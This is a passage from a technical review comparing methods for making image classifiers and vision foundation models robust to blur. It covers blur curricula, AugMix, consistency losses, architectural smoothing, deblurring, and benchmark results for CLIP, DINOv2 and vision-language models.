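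Raj and Gandhi describe the loss on sharp images as marginal, which is fair for some of these networks but not for ResNet-50. Its error on sharp images rose by five points, nearly half its original value, while its error on corrupted images fell by less than three. ConvNeXt, the most recent design of the group, lost little accuracy on sharp images and gained little on corrupted ones. The ImageNet-100 figures come from single runs, so they are less certain than the CIFAR-10 figures, which are averages of three runs.

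To find out which parts of the schedule matter, Raj and Gandhi trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several other ways.

| Training | Error on sharp images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| 20% of images blurred throughout (σ = 2) | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| Share of blurred images falls gradually (σ = 2) | 6.33% | 20.28% |
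| 20 passes at σ = 2, then sharp images only | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Sharp images first, then σ = 1, then σ = 2 | 14.95% | 35.98% |

Ordinary mixed training, with a fifth of the images blurred throughout, achieved 94% of the curriculum's gain on corrupted images and reduced accuracy on sharp ones less. Raj and Gandhi take the remaining difference of 0.44 points as a sign that early blur helps, but it could easily be due to chance, because the curriculum's error on corrupted images differs by 1.2 points between their two sets of results for the same network and data. The curriculum also blurred more images, 36% over the whole of training. Its gain probably comes mostly from continuing to use blurred images later in training, and only a little, if at all, from starting with them.

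The network that moved from blurred to sharp images without replay had a 20% error rate on sharp images, even after 180 passes through them alone. Raj and Gandhi attribute its high error to forgetting, which can explain errors on blurred images but not on sharp ones. The result looks more like the lasting harm that Achille and colleagues reported, yet the curriculum had a longer period of blur and did far less damage. The experiment also removed the σ = 1 stage along with the replay, so it can't show which of the two made the difference.

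The schedule that ended on blur is also weak evidence about order, because 160 of its 200 passes were in the σ = 2 stage. It therefore differed from the curriculum in the amount of blur as well as the timing.

Raj and Gandhi agree with Achille and colleagues that early blur lowers accuracy on sharp images, but disagree about whether the gain in robustness makes up for it. The loss is larger when the blur is stronger or lasts for more of training. Lengthening the blurred period from 5% to 40% of training reduced error on corrupted images from 19% to 17.3%, but raised error on sharp images to 9.02%. On ImageNet-100, ResNet-18's error on sharp images was 14.18% when the blur started at σ = 4, 15.24% at σ = 8 and 17.48% at σ = 16.

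Adding the curriculum to AutoAugment on CIFAR-10 reduced error on corrupted images from 18.21% to 15.04% but raised error on sharp images from 4.78% to 6.07%. Raj and Gandhi did not test whether constant blur would have improved AutoAugment as much.

### Simulating more of infant vision

Babies also have poor colour vision and see only strong contrasts. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, simulate all three limits, using measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25. Each pass through the training set advances the simulated age by one or more months. For an image w pixels wide and an acuity x, written as a fraction such as 20/600, the blur is

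σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x).

On a 224-pixel image, this gives a σ of about 9 for a newborn and 0.3 (almost no blur) for an adult with 20/20 vision. The images start in greyscale and gradually gain colour. To simulate poor contrast vision, the program splits each image into its wave patterns and deletes those whose power is below a threshold that falls with age. Blur weakens fine patterns most, but this filter deletes any weak pattern, including coarse ones.

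Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset's 1.5 million images. Ordinary training gave 62.99% accuracy on unaltered images and a shape bias of 0.34. A version of the schedule chosen for accuracy reached 65.03%, with a shape bias of 0.70. A version chosen to balance accuracy and shape bias lost about 4.3 points of accuracy and had a shape bias of 0.83. They chose these settings on a smaller image set, so the two-point gain isn't simply the best of many attempts on ecoset, but it comes from one training run.

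The balanced version also kept much of its accuracy under Gaussian blur, roughly following human results for both faces and objects. It was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with the most severe noise, blur and weather effects. The schedule has no replay, so these results seem to conflict with the forgetting seen in other object networks.

Contrast may explain much of the difference. Lu and colleagues trained separate networks with only some of the three limits. The contrast limit alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41. The contrast limit also contributed most to overall robustness. Blur alone helped mainly against JPEG compression and blur, especially defocus and motion blur, but did little against noise and weather. Human contrast vision matures more slowly than acuity, so the network is still trained on filtered images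 long after the blur has become slight, and it has less time to lose what it learned from them.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that simulated limits on colour, simulated limits on acuity, and smoothly changing scenes each improved robustness to corruptions. The networks learned from unlabelled videos of objects, so early blur may also be useful outside ordinary classification.

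Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order directly by comparing a network trained on a developmental sequence of blur, contrast and colour with one trained on the same levels in random order. The network that followed the developmental order had a clearly higher shape bias for most of training. This is better evidence for a benefit of order than Raj and Gandhi's comparison with constant blur, because both networks saw the same range of alterations. But the experiment varied blur, contrast and colour together, and it measured shape bias, which is only loosely related to accuracy on blurred images. Anyone who mainly wants robustness to blur has little reason yet to prefer a developmental schedule to mixed training, which is simpler and has no early stage to tune.

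## Which other methods give robustness to blur, and what do they cost?

AugMix has the best record among the alternatives to blur augmentation. In its original tests, it reduced errors on all four ImageNet-C blurs and raised accuracy on sharp images. However, a later comparison on ImageNet showed almost no benefit. Methods that filter or blur every image, such as R-Blur, reduce accuracy on sharp images by several points. Deblurring an image before recognition can work about as well as blur training, at least when the exact blur is known.

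### Consistency losses

In blur augmentation, a blurred copy gets the same label as the original photograph. A consistency loss uses the copy differently. It compares the network's output for the blurred copy with its output for the sharp image, and penalizes any difference. For an image x with label y and a blur kernel k, training minimizes

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(k∗x)).

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets how much that difference adds to the total loss. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is very large, the network can achieve a low total loss by giving nearly the same output for every image, so λ needs tuning.

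Suppose a network assigns a sharp photograph of a wolf a 60% probability of "wolf" and 40% of "husky". Blur augmentation trains it towards 100% "wolf" on the blurred copy, whereas a consistency loss adds a term that is lowest when the blurred copy also gets 60% and 40%. This term therefore doesn't require the network to be more confident about the blurred picture than the sharp one. But it also trains the network to repeat on the blurred copy any mistake it makes on the sharp one, and if the blur has destroyed the evidence, the network may match the two outputs by becoming less confident about the sharp picture. Because the term doesn't use the label, it can also be applied to unlabelled photographs.

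Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, used a loss of this form, but with Gaussian noise instead of blur. They wanted a network that would be stable under many small changes, and reasoned that random noise would imitate a wide range of them. One task was to rank images by similarity, scored as the number of image triplets ranked correctly minus the number ranked incorrectly. Ordinary training scored 7,312. Adding noisy images as ordinary training examples lowered the score to 6,300 for mild noise and 5,065 for stronger noise, whereas stability training raised it to 7,368.

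On ImageNet, Inception, a convolutional network, had almost the same top-1 accuracy on unaltered images with stability training (77.9%) as without it (77.8%). Stability training raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9% on heavily compressed JPEG files, and from 75.1% to 75.7% on moderately compressed ones.

None of these tests used blur. The closest was a ranking test on thumbnails of 30,000 pixels (about 173×173 if square), which lose some fine detail. Stability training raised the score on that test by only 12 points, from 7,160 to 7,172. Zheng and colleagues adjusted only the final layers of the network, because this saved computation and worked as well in their experiments as training the whole network. Adjusting only those layers might not be enough for blur, since Dodge and Karam found that VGG-16 could not adapt to blur and noise when only its final layers were trained.

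Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared the two uses of altered copies more systematically. They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes for 30 epochs, then continued for ten epochs with either a consistency loss or ordinary augmentation. When every training image had noise, augmentation was better than the consistency loss only near one strength of noise and worse elsewhere. With badly chosen settings, augmentation also made the network lose its ability to classify unaltered images. The consistency loss was much less sensitive to its settings.

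A likely reason is that the consistency loss always includes the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, so sharp images stay in training whatever the value of λ. Mixed training also keeps sharp images as long as p is below 1. When Laermann and colleagues left half of the images unaltered, augmentation caused less forgetting but produced a smaller gain at the noise strength where it had worked best.

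The consistency loss roughly doubles the work of each training pass, because the network processes two versions of each image and holds both sets of results in memory. Laermann and colleagues tested whether this extra work explained the consistency loss's advantage by training the augmented networks for twice as many passes, but the best of them improved only marginally.

Their alterations included shrinking an image and enlarging it again, which resembles blur. By the shrinking rule given earlier, reducing a 224-pixel image to 150 pixels removes about as much detail as a Gaussian blur with σ = 0.8, and reducing it to 20 pixels removes about as much as σ = 6. They found that augmentation with such images could severely harm accuracy on JPEG files. So a consistency loss might make blur training less risky for other corruptions, but confirming this would require a direct comparison on blurred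 images.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined a consistency loss with more varied changes to the training images. They argued that networks trained on particular corruptions memorize them and fail on new ones, citing Vasiljevic and colleagues among others. That is a harsh reading of the blur results, since training VGG-16 on defocus also recovered much of its accuracy under camera shake. AugMix therefore leaves out blur, noise and other edits that overlap with ImageNet-C. For each photograph, it does the following:

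1. It makes three edited copies. Each goes through one to three randomly chosen edits, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of brightness levels.
2. It averages the three copies with random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original photograph, again with a random weight.
4. It repeats the procedure to make a second mixed image.

The network then processes the original and both mixed images. The loss is

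ℓ(p₁, y) + λ · [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)] / 3,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the network's probabilities for the three images, M is their average, and KL(p‖M) = Σ p ln(p/M), summed over the classes. The part after λ is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for one mixed image and 0.3 for the other. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.19. If all three outputs agree, it is zero. It can never exceed ln 3, or about 1.1, so a single badly garbled image cannot dominate the loss.

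The table shows results for ResNet-50. The blur columns give the corruption error defined earlier, where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their own baseline, which has higher corruption errors than the ResNet-50 in the original ImageNet-C paper, so results in the table should be compared only with each other. Stylized ImageNet adds copies of the training images repainted in artistic styles, Patch Uniform fills random regions with noise, and MaxBlur pooling changes the network itself.

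| Method | Error on sharp images | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | Average of the four blurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 82 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 84.0 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74 | 83 | 81 | 77 | 78.8 |
| AutoAugment (reduced set of edits) | 22.8% | 77 | 83 | 80 | 81 | 80.3 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0% | 74 | 86 | 78 | 77 | 78.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 77 | 84 | 76 | 82 | 79.8 |
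| AugMix | 22.4% | 70 | 80 | 66 | 66 | 70.5 |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 69 | 77 | 63 | 72 | 70.3 |

AugMix lowered the average corruption error on blur by 13.5, more than twice as much as any other single method in the table, and lowered the error on sharp images by 1.5 percentage points. Adding Stylized ImageNet to AugMix barely improved robustness to blur and raised the error on sharp images by 2.8 points, though it helped more against noise, weather and digital artefacts.

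AugMix doesn't apply blur, but it may help against blur because some of its mixed images resemble motion and zoom blur. Its gains were 18 on motion blur and 14 on zoom blur, compared with 12 on defocus and 10 on glass. Averaging an image with a shifted copy of itself is a crude form of motion blur. If the copy is shifted 8 pixels to the right and has equal weight, vertical stripes that repeat every 16 pixels cancel out. A rotated copy smears the edges of the picture more than the centre, as zoom blur does. These mixtures aren't true blur, because stripes that repeat every 8 pixels survive that shift intact, but they expose the network to images in which some of the fine detail is missing or doubled. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this explanation.

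They did measure how much each part of the method contributes on CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet and averaging over all corruptions.

| Training | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| Randomly chosen edits | 17.0% |
| Randomly chosen edits and consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed images | 13.1% |
| Mixed images and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Most of AugMix's improvement in robustness came from using varied image edits and mixing them. Its consistency loss reduced error by a further 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on CIFAR-100.

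AugMix may improve the stability of a model's predictions more than their accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues used short sequences of gradually changing images and counted how often the predicted class changed from one frame to the next. On sequences with motion blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 changed its prediction 62% as often as AlexNet, while one trained with AugMix did so 30% as often. For zoom blur, the rate relative to AlexNet fell from 65% to 47%. When a robot or car identifies objects in video, predictions that keep changing can be a problem even if they are usually right.

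AugMix also avoids the trade-off between corruptions seen with low-pass filters. It improved ResNet-50's results on fog and contrast as well as on blur and noise. In tests with single striped waves, the network trained with AugMix was much less sensitive than an ordinary one to medium and high frequencies, and just as robust to low frequencies.

AugMix needs more computation. The network processes three images for each photograph, so a pass through the training set takes roughly three times as long if processing speed is the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained AugMix on ImageNet for 180 passes, and this long training may explain part of the gain on sharp images.

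### Do the gains hold up in other comparisons?

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* tests AugMix and four other general augmentations on ImageNet. RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits whose overall strength is set in advance. PixMix (*PixMix*, 2021) mixes training images with complex pictures such as fractals, whose patterns repeat at ever smaller scales, and with images computed to activate parts of a neural network. StyleAug repaints images in random styles and is a different method from Stylized ImageNet. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained for 50 passes over the training data. The last column is calculated with the break-even formula from earlier.

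| Method | Accuracy on sharp images | Average error on ImageNet-C | Break-even share of corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.48% | 69.37% | |
| AugMix | 69.33% | 69.34% | too close to tell |
| RandAugment | 68.85% | 66.88% | 20% |
| PixMix | 66.86% | 61.51% | 25% |
| DeepAugment | 65.05% | 56.68% | 26% |
| StyleAug | 54.35% | 75.52% | never |

DeepAugment reduced errors on corrupted images the most, but lowered accuracy on sharp images by 4.4 points. PixMix lowered sharp-image accuracy a little less, but also reduced errors on corrupted images less. Both methods improve overall accuracy only if at least about a quarter of the images are corrupted, whereas plain blur augmentation at scale 256 needed about one heavily blurred image in ninety. This comparison favors blur augmentation, because the results for DeepAugment and PixMix are averaged over all 15 ImageNet-C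 corruptions, including mild ones, rather than heavy blur alone.

The result for AugMix is hard to reconcile with the original paper. A small network or short training is unlikely to explain it, because *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* also reports an 11-point gain from AugMix on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 64-pixel images) with the same network and the same number of training passes. On CIFAR-10, AugMix halved the error on corrupted images, as Hendrycks and colleagues had found. The ImageNet comparison used a single run per method, so the cause remains unclear. The evidence that AugMix helps against blur on full-size photographs comes mainly from Hendrycks and his collaborators.

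These averages combine blur with other corruptions. In the earlier comparison of simulated and real blur, Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment and AugMix each reduced ResNet-50's error on simulated blur by 10 or 11 points.

The large drop in accuracy from StyleAug may be due to a lack of nearly unaltered training images. The 2025 paper explains this by noting that a small change to an image can affect a network's output in the same way as a small change to its weights. If training keeps the loss low for all images close to the original, it should also keep it low when the weights change slightly. The paper calls such a solution a flat minimum and proves, under certain assumptions, a tighter bound on its error when test images differ from training images.

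To test this, the researchers measured how far each augmentation moves an image, as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. On ImageNet, about 3% of the images altered by AugMix or DeepAugment stayed within a distance of 50, compared with 1.7% for PixMix, 1% for RandAugment and 0.1% for StyleAug. These results fit StyleAug's failure but don't predict the size of the other methods' gains, since AugMix kept the most images close to the original and had the smallest of those gains. Blur augmentation doesn't meet the theory's condition at all, because it changes an image only in the few ways that blur can and leaves most nearby images out of training. It can still make a network robust to blur, so the condition isn't necessary for robustness to one known corruption.

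A harsher approach is to search for the alterations that are hardest for the classifier. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) does this by passing each training image through an image-processing network and adjusting that network's weights to raise the classifier's loss. The results depend heavily on which image-processing network is used. Without any other augmentation, VQ-VAE, which compresses and reconstructs images, reduced error on blur from 71.4% to 66.8% but lowered accuracy on sharp images from 74.9% to 60.3%. EDSR, which enlarges images, reduced error on blur by 1.6 points but lowered accuracy on sharp images by 1.8 points. A third network, U-Net, worsened results on both blurred and sharp images. The VQ-VAE version would improve overall accuracy only if more than 76% of images were blurred, and the EDSR version only if more than 53% were.

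### Smoothing inside the network

The methods so far change the training images or the loss. Another option is to change the network so that it relies less on the finest detail. The simplest design puts a low-pass filter in front of the network. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, this improved robustness to blur but lowered accuracy on sharp and foggy images, because the filter removes fine detail from every image. A network with separate branches for coarse and fine structure could in principle avoid that drop in accuracy if it learned to ignore the fine branch when an image is blurred.

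MaxBlur pooling smooths the signals later in the network. Convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their maps of responses, often by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. This can discard information erratically. For example, max pooling over pairs turns a row of responses that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the image moves by one pixel, the pairs become (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the output is 1 everywhere and the pattern is lost.

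MaxBlur pooling first takes the maximum at every position, then averages neighbouring values, and then drops every second value. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the same row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 at every position after it. The largest change in any output falls from 1 to 0.25.

In the AugMix comparison, MaxBlur pooling lowered the average corruption error on blur from 84.0 to 78.8 and reduced the error on sharp images by 0.9 points. It helped less on blur than on any other group of corruptions, and its gain on weather effects was nearly twice as large. On gradually changing sequences, it made predictions clearly more stable when the image shifted sideways but only slightly more stable under motion blur. These results fit its design, which deals with small shifts and does not train the network to recognize blurred objects. Hendrycks and colleagues used ready-made MaxBlur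 networks but trained the others themselves, so differences in training may also have affected the results. Patch Uniform matched MaxBlur pooling's average error on blur without changing the architecture, but it was 1.5 points less accurate on sharp images.

### R-Blur

R-Blur is modelled on the human eye, which sees fine detail and strong colour only near the point of gaze. Shah, Kashaf and Raj, in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), apply it to every image before the network processes it, in training and in use. It adds a little Gaussian noise, chooses a point of gaze, and then makes the picture blurrier and greyer with distance from that point. For an image W pixels wide, the blur at each pixel is

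σ = 0.05 · W · (1 − a),

where a is an estimate of how sharply the eye would see that part of the image. On a 224-pixel image, the blur reaches σ = 10.9 far from the point of gaze. In training, the point is random. In use, a second network predicts five places where a person would look, and the classifier averages its outputs over them.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
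|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 33.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% |

VOneBlock replaces the start of the network with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and adds random variation to their responses. Shah and colleagues used corrupted images covering 17 of the 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C and its extras. They left out Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise because R-Blur itself applies them, but kept defocus blur, which is similar to Gaussian blur.

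R-Blur gained 5.4 points of accuracy on corrupted images and lost 9.8 on unaltered ones, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 64% of images are corrupted. On ecoset, which has fewer and broader classes, it gained 6.2 points and lost 7.9, which lowers that threshold to 56%. On the mildest ImageNet corruptions, R-Blur was about a point less accurate than the ordinary network, but on the most severe it reached about 23% accuracy, compared with 13% for the ordinary network.

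Shah and colleagues show results for blur alone only in a plot. Across most groups of corruptions, R-Blur had the highest median accuracy at the greatest severity, but its advantage was largest on noise, possibly in part because noise was added in training. That training noise was also the most important component against adversarial attacks, the paper's main subject. On a ten-class version of ecoset, removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack from about 44% to 11%, and removing the blur lowered it to 17%.

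Choosing better gaze points might recover much of the lost accuracy. Shah and colleagues tried 49 gaze points on each image and counted the image as correctly classified if the network was right for any of them. By that measure, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images rose by about 10 percentage points, to the level of the ordinary network. But this test is generous because it gives the network 49 chances and uses the true label to pick the best, which a real system couldn't do.

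With one point of gaze, blurring the image made training and use only about 1.1 times slower. Averaging over five fixed points made the network 3.3 times slower in use, and predicting the five points for each image made it 12.9 times slower. Predicted points were no better than fixed ones in the ten-class test, so most of that extra time may be unnecessary.

### Deblurring before recognition

A system can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to restore the sharp image x. The blurred image b is approximately k∗x plus noise, where k is the blur kernel. Blurring multiplies the amplitude at each spatial frequency by a factor K. If k is known, dividing by K reverses this, but it also divides the noise by K. For example, a Gaussian with σ = 2 reduces a wave of 0.25 cycles per pixel to about 0.7% of its amplitude, and undoing that would multiply the noise at that frequency by about 140. Where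 a disk kernel has removed a frequency completely, K is zero and division can't recover it.

Deblurring programs search for an image that looks like a natural photograph and that would match the blurred picture if it were blurred. On images blurred with a disk of radius 8, the program that Vasiljevic and colleagues used restored VGG-16's top-5 accuracy to 87%, about the same as fine-tuning on a mixture of blurs.

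That comparison slightly favours deblurring, because the program was given the exact kernel, while the network was fine-tuned on several. Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested a network with the same advantage, fine-tuned only on that kernel, and it reached 88.3%. Deblurring takes about four minutes per image, whereas fine-tuning adds no time when the network is used. The test used ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, so deblurring all of them would take one graphics processor nearly four weeks.

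Newer deblurring networks typically produce a sharper image in a single pass, without being given the kernel, so four minutes per image is no longer a fair estimate of the time deblurring takes. But they still have to infer missing detail from the photographs they learned from, and a plausible texture may be wrong for the object in the picture. They are also trained to match the sharp original, which is not quite the same as producing an image that a classifier will label correctly. In Sayed and Brostow's detection study, training on blur with corrected boxes still worked better than deblurring first.

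Deblurring has an advantage when the recognition model can't be retrained. It need not reduce accuracy on sharp images if the system detects which images are blurred and deblurs only those.

### Adjusting the network at test time

Another remedy that doesn't need labels or retraining is to update the network's batch normalization. In each such layer, the network rescales a response a to

(a − μ) / √v,

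where μ and v are the mean and variance of that response, and then applies a learned scale and offset. The network normally uses values of μ and v stored during training, which describe sharp images. Blur changes them. Suppose a filter for fine detail has responses with a standard deviation of 2 on sharp images and 0.5 on blurred ones. With the stored variance, the blurred responses reach the next layer with a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, so the next layer receives a signal that is four times too weak.

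To correct this, the system collects a batch of blurred images, measures the mean and variance of each response on them, and uses those values in place of the stored ones. In the example, the standard deviation returns to 1. If the batch contains only n images, the new values will be unreliable, and a compromise is to combine them with the stored ones:

μ = (N · μ_stored + n · μ_new) / (N + n),

and likewise for v. Here N sets how many images' worth of trust the stored values receive.

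The method restores the strength of signals but not the information lost to blur. For example, a filter that responds to fur can't recover fur texture that blur has removed, and amplifying its remaining output may amplify noise. The method also assumes that the images in a batch are blurred in much the same way, which is true for a camera with a fixed focusing error but not for a stream of mostly sharp photographs with an occasional blurred one. It works only for networks that have batch normalization, such as ResNets, which excludes the original VGG-16 and most vision transformers.

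### Gains and costs compared

The blur measurements in the table come from different networks and tests, so they show the kind of trade-off each method makes but don't strictly rank the methods. "Corruption error" is the average over the four ImageNet-C blurs relative to AlexNet, and a dash marks a figure that the works discussed above do not give. The two DeepAugment figures come from different networks.

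| Method | Gain under blur | Change in accuracy on sharp images | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur augmentation (VGG-16, four radii) | 26.0 points, top-5, radius 8 | −0.3 points, top-5 | three passes of fine-tuning |
| Stability training | – | +0.1 points | two images processed for each one |
| AugMix | corruption error 84.0 to 70.5 | +1.5 points | three images processed for each one |
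| Stylized ImageNet | corruption error 84.0 to 79.8 | −3.3 points | repainting the training images |
| DeepAugment | 10 points | −4.4 points | – |
| PixMix | – | −2.6 points | – |
| Adversarial augmentation with EDSR | 1.6 points | −1.8 points | – |
| MaxBlur pooling | corruption error 84.0 to 78.8 | +0.9 points | – |
| Low-pass filter before the network | 7.8 points, defocus | −5.4 points | one filter per image |
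| R-Blur | – | −9.8 points | 1.1 times slower training, up to 12.9 times slower use |
| Deblurring with the known kernel | 25.4 points, top-5, radius 8 | none if sharp images are left alone | about four minutes per image in 2016 |
| Updated batch normalization | – | none if sharp images keep the stored values | measuring a batch of test images |

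## How do large pretrained vision models cope with blur?

Large pretrained vision models still lose accuracy on blurry images. In tests published in 2026, moderate blur lowered the ImageNet accuracy of two of them by roughly 4 to 9 points, and mild glass blur lowered the accuracy of models that answer questions about images by about 8 points on average. Larger models are often more accurate on both sharp and blurred images, but they do not reliably lose less accuracy from blur.

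### Blur in pretraining

A foundation model is a large network trained once on a broad collection of data for use in many tasks. The networks in the early blur experiments learned from about 1.3 million labelled photographs. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) selected 1.7 billion images from 17 billion on Instagram as the main part of their training set. Their largest model is a transformer with 6.7 billion weights, about 50 times as many as VGG-16.

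The large datasets used for pretraining include blurry photographs that nobody added on purpose. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar blur, noise and other defects. They also measured the distance between datasets using FID, which compares the features that a network extracts from the images. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from a new test set of artificial distortions, such as mosaics and pasted stickers.

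Li and colleagues conclude that a good ImageNet-C score no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar defects, because the model may have trained on images with the same defects. They did not count the blurry images, and the FID comparison combines all corruptions. But even if only 1% of LAION-400M were blurry, that would be four million images, three times the size of ImageNet's training set. Some of the robustness that seems to come from scale may therefore come from unplanned training on blurry images.

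Some developers also blur images on purpose. DINOv3 learns without labels, by a self-supervised method. For each photograph, the training program cuts out two large crops and eight small ones, and trains a "student" network to match the features that a "teacher" network produces. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The loss in the first phase of training is

L = L_image + L_patch + 0.1 · L_spread.

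The first term compares features of whole crops, and the second compares features of small patches. The third spreads the features of different images apart, which discourages the student from giving every image the same features.

DINOv3's pretraining also alters the training images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) suggests that two of these alterations, blur and scaling, help explain why a detector built on DINOv3 stayed accurate on blurred images. When one view of an image is blurred and another is sharp, training the model to match their features works like a consistency loss.

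OpenAI trained CLIP's image network and text network together so that a photograph and its caption receive similar features. This objective does not require blurred copies of the photographs, though some of the photographs may already be blurry.

### How far blur moves a model's features

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP models and two models from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The CLIP models were trained on 400 million image-text pairs and the DINOv2 models on 142 million unlabelled images. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, which can be treated as a point on a sphere of radius 1. The researchers applied nine kinds of alteration at five strengths each, then found the smallest ball that contained the points for all versions of an image. The ball has a radius of 0 if the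 alteration did not change the features, and its maximum radius is 1.

Only two of the nine alterations, defocus and glass blur, count as blur in this report, although the paper also describes fog, frost and elastic distortion as "blurring". Under defocus, the average radius was 0.108 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.146 for the DINOv2 model of the same size. If all versions of an image fit in a ball of radius r, the cosine similarity between any two of them is at least 1 − 2r², where 1 means identical features. These radii give lower bounds of about 0.98 and 0.96. Defocus therefore moved the features only slightly, but a small shift can still change the answer if similar classes lie close together.

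To measure the effect on accuracy, Liu and colleagues had CLIP ViT-L/14 classify images "zero-shot", meaning it compared each image's features with the text features of the class names and chose the closest, without training on labelled examples. For DINOv2, they used the larger ViT-g/14 and added a one-layer classifier trained on labelled images, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

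| Test images | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |

Glass blur lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4 percentage points (written as "9.4%" in the paper), a loss of about 14% of the model's correct answers. For both models, the two blurs lowered ImageNet accuracy more than any of the other seven alterations. On Food101, simulated frost lowered accuracy more than the blurs did.

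These averages include very mild blur, with defocus disks 1 to 5 pixels in radius, compared with 3 to 10 in ImageNet-C. CLIP does much worse in a harsher test. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 24.2% under defocus, 15.7% under glass blur, 24.5% under motion blur and 22.6% under zoom blur, compared with 55.6% on images with altered brightness. Stronger corruption probably explains these low figures, though the use of a different version of CLIP could also contribute.

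Across the nine alterations, the further a model's features moved, the more accuracy it tended to lose on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.92 for CLIP and 0.89 for DINOv2. However, defocus moved CLIP's features furthest, while glass blur reduced its accuracy more. The distance is less useful for comparing models, because one model may place classes further apart than another. *Align & Invert* (2025) reports that DINOv2's features for 100 ImageNet images stayed close to those of the originals even when blur changed the images substantially. This is consistent with DINOv2's smaller losses in the table, but similar features do not guarantee a correct answer.

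### Answering questions about blurred images

A vision-language model joins an image network to a language model so people can ask questions about a picture in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion weights. They used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which depend more on knowledge and reasoning.

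Their 49 kinds of alteration included five blurs, each at a low, middle and high severity. The Gaussian blurs had radii of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 pixels, the defocus disks had radii of 1, 3 and 5, and the motion kernels were 5, 9 and 15 pixels long. Zoom blur enlarged the image by 2, 6 or 10%, and glass blur used a Gaussian with σ = 0.5, 0.9 or 1.3. The table gives the accuracy loss on MMBench in percentage points, averaged within each family, for the nine models that answered directly. "Upsampling" means enlarging the image by interpolation.

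| Family | Glass blur, low | Glass blur, high | Zoom blur, high | Elastic distortion, high | Upsampling, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 4.1 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 28.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 30.6 |
| Molmo2 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 24.7 | 33.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 23.4 | 32.1 |

At high severity, zoom blur was the third most harmful alteration on average, after upsampling and elastic distortion. It did slightly more harm than turning the picture upside down, which lowered scores by 10.3 points. The strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point.

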